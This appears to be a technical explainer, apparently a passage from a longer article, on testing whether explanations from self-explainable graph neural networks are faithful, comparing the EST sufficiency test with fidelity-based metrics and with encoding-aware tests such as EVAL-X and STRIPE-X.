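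Azzolin and colleagues also prove that if EST tried every graph, it would accept every prime implicant, which is a subgraph that guarantees the prediction and has no unnecessary parts. It would reject any explanation that doesn't preserve the prediction on its own. It would also reject the smallest subgraph that does, unless that subgraph is a prime implicant. For example, it would reject the green node, which is the smallest subgraph that preserves the prediction but isn't a prime implicant.

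These guarantees don't hold when EST uses only 50 random samples. The proof requires the explanation to be tested by itself, but in the example with 13 other nodes, only one random sample in 8,192 would leave all of them out. A tester should therefore add the bare explanation to the sample, which requires one extra run and makes the Fid− test part of EST.

Passing EST doesn't prove sufficiency either. If none of 50 samples changes the prediction, up to about 6% of all possible samples could still change it, at 95% confidence. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies a related problem, in which an outside auditor collects a model's decisions and explanations and checks them for consistency. The paper proves that the auditor may need an enormous number of queries, especially when the data have many features.

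### Networks trained in the ordinary way

Codes can also arise unintentionally. Azzolin and colleagues trained the same three designs with their usual objectives, but chose settings that favored short explanations. The table shows seven of the ten networks that learned their task well enough to analyze.

| Data and network | Accuracy | EST | Fid− | Robust Fid− | What the explanations showed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
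| Colored nodes, GSAT | 100.0% | 59.3% | 12.0% | 6.2% | One red or one blue node |
| Colored nodes, SMGNN | 98.9% | 86.8% | 54.1% | 77.6% | Green and violet nodes |
| Digits, GSAT | 94.7% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 5.3% | The digit and some background |
| Digits, SMGNN | 86.8% | 99.5% | 68.9% | 95.5% | Background |
| Sentences, GSAT | 84.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | The whole sentence |
| Sentences, DIR | 82.5% | 49.5% | 37.8% | 14.4% | Punctuation and common words |
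| Sentences, SMGNN | 83.0% | 4.3% | 1.7% | 4.4% | Emotional words |

The last column gives examples from individual training runs. In one run of SMGNN on the colored nodes, the network marked both the green and violet nodes for class 0 and nothing for class 1. Fid− accepted all the class 0 explanations, while EST rejected 99% of them.

GSAT's explanations for the colored nodes are less obviously wrong. A single red node for class 0 and a single blue one for class 1 point to the right colors, but they don't show that the network has to compare the two totals. In one run, Fid− rejected only 0.9% of these explanations, while EST rejected 58.7%.

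These results show that ordinary training can produce codes, but not how often it does. The researchers deliberately pushed for short explanations, for example by reducing the share of nodes that DIR keeps from 50% to 1% on the colored graphs and from 60% to 10% on the sentences. The same design could also work well on one dataset and badly on another. SMGNN highlighted emotional words in the sentences but background in the digit images.

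### False alarms and padding

A test that rejected every explanation would have a perfect rejection ratio on false ones, so a useful test must also accept good ones. Azzolin and colleagues therefore measured the rejection ratio, where lower is better, on explanations designed to contain everything needed for the prediction. These were all the red nodes for class 0 and all the blue nodes for class 1 in the colored-node dataset, and the digit and the pixels around it in the digit dataset.

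| Metric | Colored nodes | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| Fid− | 1% | 1–22% |
| Robust Fid− | 0–1% | 1–15% |
| Suf | 76–93% | 35–86% |
| CF | 13–57% | 7–93% |
| EST | 1% | 1–7% |

EST did well, while Suf rejected most of the good explanations. On the colored graphs, complement swapping combines the red nodes of one graph with the blue nodes of another, which can change the correct answer. Because Suf also rejected good explanations, its 99% on the false digit explanations is weaker evidence that it can tell good explanations from bad ones.

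There was no such check on MUTAG, because nobody knows exactly what a sufficient explanation of those predictions would contain. This matters because EST changes molecules so much that most samples are fragments and loose atoms, unlike any molecule in the training data. EST keeps an edge between two nodes outside the explanation only if it keeps both nodes and the edge itself, which happens for one in eight such edges on average. The network's erratic output on these graphs may partly explain EST's 94–97% on MUTAG and its rejection of 64.5% and 75.2% of explanations from normally trained GSAT and SMGNN networks.

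Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk because they would rather reject some faithful explanations than miss an unfaithful one. That suits an auditor looking for hidden use of sensitive information, but a developer comparing explainers may need a more balanced test. The tester can estimate the effect by keeping more of the complement in each sample, although this also makes counterexamples harder to find.

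Like Fid−, EST can't detect padding, and the full graph always scores zero, as it did for GSAT on the sentences. A tester should report the size of the explanation next to its EST score. The tester can also remove one part of the explanation at a time and rerun EST. If EST still finds no counterexample, that part may be padding.

### How far this applies to post-hoc explainers

An ordinary GNN makes its prediction without using the explanation, so a post-hoc explainer can't pass it a code. This makes necessity tests useful again. Suppose an ordinary GNN compares the numbers of red and blue nodes, and an explainer wrongly highlights the green node. Removing that node changes neither number, so Fid+ is zero, which indicates that the explanation is wrong.

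Fid− would still miss the error, because the green node alone also produces a tie, for which this GNN predicts class 0. EST would detect the error, because adding one blue node changes the prediction. EST requires only a model that can run on altered graphs, so it also works for post-hoc explanations, although the published results cover only self-explainable networks.

Codes can return if the evaluation trains a new model on the explanations, or if the explainer learns together with a predictor. In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) give a general definition in which an explanation encodes the label if the choice of features helps to predict the label even when the values of those features are known. They describe an example from *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) in which the explanation of a handwritten digit was a single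 black background pixel. The pixel's value was uninformative, but its position predicted the digit with over 90% accuracy.

A simpler example from Puli and colleagues uses three fair coins, $a$, $b$ and $c$. If $c$ is heads, the label matches $a$ 90% of the time. If $c$ is tails, it matches $b$ 90% of the time. The explanation shows $a$ when $c$ is heads and $b$ when $c$ is tails, but never shows $c$. The value of $a$ alone predicts the label with 70% accuracy. Also knowing that the explanation shows $a$ raises the accuracy to 90%, because $a$ is shown only when $c$ is heads.

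Puli and colleagues prove that ROAR, the test that retrains a model without the top-ranked features, gives this explanation a perfect score, because the other two coins don't help predict the label once the relevant coin is gone. Necessity tests have the same weakness with the green node. A test that measures only necessity can't detect that the explanation left out $c$.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* proposes a test called EVAL-X, which trains a model on randomly chosen features so that it can't learn to infer the label from which features were chosen. Puli and colleagues show that the explanation with the highest possible EVAL-X score never encodes the label. But if explanations may contain only one coin, EVAL-X still scores the encoding explanation higher than one that always shows $c$. Their own test, STRIPE-X, penalizes encoding and always ranks non-encoding explanations above encoding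 ones. Azzolin and colleagues argue that training on randomly chosen features doesn't transfer easily to graphs, because removing random nodes can change the correct label. In the colored-node task, a class 0 graph could become a class 1 graph while keeping its old label, and the evaluation model would learn from contradictory examples.

A different check suits networks that explain their predictions through named concepts. *Exploring Concept Subspace for Self-explainable Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (2026) replaces the concepts the model retrieved with random ones. If the model stays accurate, it must be passing information about the label through concepts unrelated to the input. The paper recommends a small, carefully chosen set of concepts to limit this leakage.

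### Weaker checks

One common check of a metric is whether its score gets worse as a good explanation is made more random. The robust scores of Zheng and colleagues mostly passed this check. Yet in the benchmark by Azzolin and colleagues, the robust Fid− rejected at most 11% of the false explanations on the colored-node task. The check by Zheng and colleagues used patterns of edges, while the colored-node task depends only on nodes, so a metric can rank damaged explanations correctly in one setting and miss a completely false explanation in another. Randomizing explanations also doesn't test a metric on codes, which a network can select precisely because they preserve the prediction.

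The other common check, agreement with a planted motif, assumes that the network uses the whole motif and nothing else. Azzolin and colleagues showed that this assumption can fail. They added two colored patches to each digit image, with a different color for each digit. The explanations from two networks, SMGNN and GSAT, matched the digit and its surroundings with F1 scores above 99%. But when they swapped the colors for those of other digits, accuracy fell from almost 100% to 0.1% for SMGNN and 3.4% for GSAT, so the networks depended heavily on colors that the explanations left out. EST rejected 51% of SMGNN's explanations and 54% of GSAT's. Fid− rejected 51% and 45%, and the robust Fid− rejected none and 16%.

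For an ordinary GNN that classifies nodes, a tester can make explanations known to be wrong without training another network. Message passing covers a limited distance, so an explanation made up only of nodes too far away to affect the prediction must be wrong. An explanation that contains everything close enough to affect the prediction must be sufficient. If a sufficiency metric rates the distant nodes as sufficient or the complete explanation as insufficient, the tester should find out why before using the metric to compare explainers.
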